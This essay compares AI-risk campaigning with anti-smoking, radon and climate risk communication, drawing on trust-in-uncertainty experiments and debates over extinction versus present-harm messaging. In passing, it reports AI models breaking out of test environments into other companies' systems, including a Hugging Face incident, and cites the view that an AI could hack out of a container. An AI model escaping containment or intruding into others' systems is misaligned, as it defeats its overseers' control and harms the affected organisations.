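Legislators who taxed cigarettes could point to people smoking had already killed, but a ban on superintelligence would rest on a forecast. AI differs from the health cases in other ways, and each difference makes some of the older findings less applicable to AI, while others still apply.

### What one person can do

Smokers can quit and householders can test their basements for radon, but nobody can make AI safe alone. This mainly limits how well the findings about self-protection apply to AI. The how-to video in Columbus came with an order form for a radon test kit, and AI has no equivalent. Frightening messages probably still work better when they offer a credible remedy, but if that remedy is a law or a treaty, the climate experiments on collective efficacy are a better guide than the radon trials.

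Even climate change differs from AI here, which should help AI campaigners. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while only a handful of companies and a dozen or two states matter for advanced AI. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* adds that cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's machinery for trillions of dollars, while AI safety measures would cost very little by comparison. The comparison leaves out the value of any AI that people would have to delay or give up. AI campaigners need to persuade enough voters and officials to constrain a few firms, not change how millions of people live, so the research on legislators and building codes applies better than the research on habits.

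This also affects whom a campaign should blame. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns against moralising about actions an audience cannot take, because this shifts responsibility away from the people who can act. A campaign that shamed people for using chatbots would make this mistake.

### No deaths to count

The EPA can estimate never-smokers' risk from radon because it had data on lung cancer in miners. Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe that way. The New York booklets with numbers helped homeowners match their worry to their radon readings, but there is no equivalent reading for AI risk. An AI campaign also can't show victims of a catastrophe, as Tips From Former Smokers showed people harmed by smoking. The mental-models approach applies better to AI, because campaigners can still find out how people think AI could cause a catastrophe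 and correct the mistakes that matter. Real incidents can help, but so far they illustrate only the early steps toward a catastrophe.

Progress on AI risk is also hard to measure. A second radon test shows whether the fan worked, and climate campaigners can celebrate new wind farms. By contrast, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* says that success in AI safety may look like a slightly better understanding of neural networks, or another year without a disaster. This makes it harder to write messages about collective efficacy, which need victories to describe. AI campaigners can point to new laws, but these don't show that the danger has shrunk.

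The risk from radon rises steadily with exposure, and each tenth of a degree of warming adds some harm. AI may instead have a threshold beyond which people lose control of it, but nobody knows where it lies. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had never described it that way. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, climate campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. AI campaigners who guess where the threshold lies, by naming a date or a level of capability, could end up having to do the same.

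### Disputed odds and the cost of admitting doubt

Scientists eventually agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, but informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about 1% to more than 90%. AI risk campaigners therefore can't reuse messages that rely on scientific consensus, and they may worry that people will trust them less if they admit the disagreement.

Experiments suggest that adding a range to an estimate reduces trust very little. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could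 be higher or lower. The table pools this experiment with three similar ones and shows effects relative to the estimate alone, as standardised effect sizes (d).

| Outcome | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The sentence probably did more damage because it set no limit on how wrong the number might be. The researchers also tested a range on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain, but readers trusted the figure and the statisticians as much with the range as without it.

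Warnings about AI, unlike unemployment figures, describe the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) compared forecasts with figures about the past during the pandemic. They told some of 2,309 British adults that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and told others how many had died in the past week. Both groups saw the number either with or without a range, which was 371 to 1,081 for the forecast. The range did not reliably lower trust in the number or its source in either group. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a range around future deaths made people trust scientists less, but such results are unusual. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall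 effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 found no effect in either direction.

The average may hide differences between audiences. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more among people who already believed what the evidence showed. If that holds for AI, a campaigner who admits uncertainty risks losing more trust among her supporters than among sceptics. However, van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared people with positive and negative views of immigration.

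These results apply to AI only in part. Readers who saw that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", with no best estimate, trusted the number less than readers who saw a single figure. Adding the same range to an estimate of 116,000 did not detectably reduce trust. A researcher who says "about 10%, and probably between 3% and 25%" is therefore less likely to lose readers' trust than a campaigner who says that experts' estimates run from 1% to 90%. The campaigner has no best estimate, and her range reflects disagreement among experts rather than a margin of error.

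People often react badly when experts disagree. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) distinguishes this from numerical uncertainty, which usually does little harm, and cites an experiment in which conflicting claims about red meat and cancer lowered trust in scientists. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), three Australian samples read short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. Readers believed the claim less when the critic worked in the same field as the scientist. Students somewhat discounted criticism from people with a vested interest, but the other two samples largely ignored that interest. Pointing out that a prominent sceptic profits from AI may therefore do little to restore belief in the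 danger.

Campaigners may do better to admit the disagreement and recommend a precaution. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a Canadian study in which participants read that experts disagreed about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions. One marginal result is weak evidence, but the approach suits AI because people who disagree about the odds can still agree on testing the most powerful systems.

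A message can keep people's trust without persuading them. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) found that readers trusted balanced messages at least as much as persuasive ones, but that a persuasive message about nuclear power won it more support. For vaccines, the two kinds of message led to similar intentions. Expressing uncertainty may also limit a message's reach, since *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that it slows the spread of science messages online. And more trust doesn't necessarily lead to more action. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports that raising trust in science among 3,761 people did not change their intentions to wash their hands, wear masks or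 get vaccinated.

Admitting uncertainty has a clearer advantage when a forecast turns out wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The other half heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. Then they learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust and willingness fell in both groups but fell further among those who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34 for each), even though the new figure was also outside the range given to the other group. An AI campaigner who forecasts a disaster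 by a certain year has the same reason to give a range and explain it.

### Warnings from the makers

Tobacco firms disputed the danger of their product, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have warned about the danger of theirs. Some employees go further. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) mentions workers at one AI company who posted gloomy messages in September about AI ending human life. These warnings make the lessons of the truth campaign less applicable to AI, because that campaign targeted companies that had hidden a danger. AI campaigners would have to accuse executives of something else, such as continuing to build a technology they say is dangerous.

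Such warnings also raise a question that smokers never faced. When a company says it fears its own product and then releases a new version a month later, people may decide that it is reckless or that it doesn't mean what it says, so research on trust in messengers still applies. Joint statements by scientists and executives also risk putting off people who distrust scientists. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study by Aklin and Urpelainen in which stronger expert consensus raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who did not, possibly because it looked like collusion.

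### How much time there is

Anti-smoking campaigns had decades to take effect. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, thinks there may be no time to start with familiar problems and gradually introduce people to superintelligence. He notes that the heads of AI laboratories talk of AI outperforming human AI researchers within one to four years. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends a long-term approach, arguing that the most serious risks are further off. But that essay is from 2023, before AI models had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems.

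If time is short, campaigners can't rely on methods that take years, such as changing what a generation of teenagers thinks is normal or waiting until people have seen a message six times. But fading effects matter less. A message that works for a week is of little use against a smoking habit, but it may be enough if the legislature votes that week. Evidence about timing, such as the polls that reached New Mexico's legislators before a vote, becomes more useful.

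A sudden incident could also speed up action, but only if campaigners are ready for it. *Notes from the other existential risk* draws on the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and workable ideas as well as a crisis. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to action on climate change in proportion to the problem. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people were shocked, but others replied that the models' guardrails had been deliberately switched off for the test, and the news turned to other stories. The essay concludes that AI safety has plenty of policy ideas but lacks a broad movement to keep up the pressure.

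### Benefits that people feel

AI differs from radon and tobacco in how much people stand to gain from it. A family gives up nothing it enjoys when a fan removes radon from the basement. Smokers who quit give up a pleasure, but AI already helps people at work and at school, and its makers promise much more, including cures for diseases. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a public that went from discussing human extinction to using AI to plan children's birthday parties.

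Campaigners may therefore need stronger evidence for AI than they would for radon. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites some evidence that people accept a lot of scientific uncertainty when the benefits are large compared with the risk. This problem didn't arise in the radon trials, because testing took only a little money and effort. The research on reactance may matter more, since users could hear a warning as a threat to take their tools away. Support for regulation should hold up better if campaigners make clear that they want to limit the most powerful future systems and leave today's chatbots alone. Even then, opponents can reply that the limits would delay new medicines.

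### Present harms or extinction

People who want action on AI disagree about what to talk about first. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues for starting with everyday harms. When Anthropic surveyed the public, 64% were concerned about job losses and 27% about rogue AI, the least common concern. At a recent United Nations meeting on AI, the loudest applause went to a call to protect children. The essay says that climate campaigners spent years on graphs, technical terms and doom before they learned to start with things people cared about, such as heat closing their children's schools.

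This approach can do more than get attention. A regulator set up to deal with fraud or children's safety would have staff and legal powers that it could later use against larger dangers, and early victories would encourage supporters. Campaigners can also be candid in plain language. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with the ordinary wish for technology to work as intended, and saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk".

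Soares thinks that people who fear extinction should say so. He argues that listeners notice when someone isn't giving her real reason for alarm, because the secondary problems she raises never quite explain it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he applies this to SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its authors to be explicit about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of its authors concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for an annual report. He admits that the outcome fits both explanations.

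Soares's other evidence is mostly about who praised his book. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also recalls a dinner where worried guests talked cautiously about Iran's nuclear programme, but an elected official then said he feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. These stories show that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning. But most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment on the book, and people who agree to endorse a book are not a representative sample. His advice also concerns what people say, not how they say it, and he accepts that arrogance can provoke backlash.

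Soares's better argument, which doesn't depend on anecdotes, is that a law against deepfakes would do nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 12 people in 100 to support AI regulation, and a quarter of them (3) would also support limits on superintelligence. A message about extinction persuades only 6, but two-thirds of them (4) would support the limits. The jobs message wins more support for regulation in general, but the extinction message wins more support for the limits. If half of the people persuaded by the jobs message supported the limits, it would win more support for both. The tests that ranked AI messages did not measure what share of the people persuaded by each message would support such limits, so they can't settle the dispute.

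Some critics distrust talk of extinction. In an AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that while tobacco firms cast doubt on present harm, AI executives draw attention to future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and praised their voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that promises of imminent human-level AI distort debates about its effects on society.

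This order of events is suggestive, but talk of extinction may not have changed von der Leyen's mind, since companies also lobby in more ordinary ways. The headline experiments found no sign that such talk makes individual readers care less about present harms. A company's motive is also weak evidence of whether its warning is true, and many people who give the same warning have nothing to sell. The critics' point is still useful to campaigners, who can show their independence by asking for binding rules if executives want voluntary ones.

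Other critics doubt that superintelligence would upend everything. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will limit how fast it changes the world. They regard resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI's harms, as the most neglected defence. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

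Resilience has a practical advantage for campaigners because more people can act on it. A hospital can strengthen its computer security without waiting for a treaty. Resilience also doesn't depend on controlling every AI developer. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, who argue that prevention becomes less feasible as more companies build advanced AI. The essay criticizes climate campaigners for long treating adaptation as surrender, as Al Gore did in 1992 when he called faith in it a kind of laziness.

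The weakness of this view is that nobody can recover from extinction. If AI could kill everyone quickly, better hospitals and backup systems might only delay it, and prevention would have to come first. But if organisations slow AI down as much as Kapoor and colleagues expect, there will be time to notice damage and repair it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that the idea is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that the idea is wrong.

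### Is it right to alarm people?

A campaign that frightens people about a risk experts dispute can harm them even if it succeeds. Some will lie awake over a danger they can do almost nothing about. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* argues that experts have a duty of care towards their audience because they speak from a stronger position. Butterick complains that science-fiction scenarios mostly convey fear and don't point towards realistic policies, although he finds it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of a container.

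Fear can also justify extreme measures. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large AI training runs. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* accepts his logic but calls the article bad communication, because it rushes readers through a long argument. There is also a more serious ethical problem, because someone who believes that AI will certainly kill everyone has a reason to accept almost any sacrifice to stop it. By exaggerating the probability, campaigners may win support for measures that do more harm than good.

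Campaigners can reply that silence misleads people too. Someone who hears only advertisements for AI will reasonably assume that the experts aren't worried. Soares argues that society will not stop a dangerous race if it doesn't know the race is happening. A warning can also be justified when the probability is low. The EPA advises never-smokers to fix their homes at a lifetime risk of under 1%, so a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% has a comparable reason to speak up, and many more lives would be at stake. But her figure is a judgment rather than a calculation from past deaths, so she should explain her reasoning.

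Withholding information can also damage trust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of this group felt that key information had been missing. The survey shows that officials risk increasing scepticism when they leave out doubts to keep people calm. It doesn't prove that fuller information would have persuaded these people, because those who already distrust vaccines may be quick to blame the authorities.

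The argument against silence justifies telling people about the danger, but not frightening them as much as possible. A campaigner who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% should say 5%, admit that others put it much lower or higher, and suggest something her audience can do. The experiments on numerical ranges suggest that she would lose little trust by doing so.

The same standard applies to people who prefer to talk about present harms. One way to check for manipulation is to ask whether the audience would feel cheated if they learned why the campaigner had chosen her message. Someone who worries about both job losses and extinction can honestly begin with jobs because more people care about them. The audience would have more reason to feel cheated by a campaigner who cares only about extinction but talks about data centres' water use because that message tests better.
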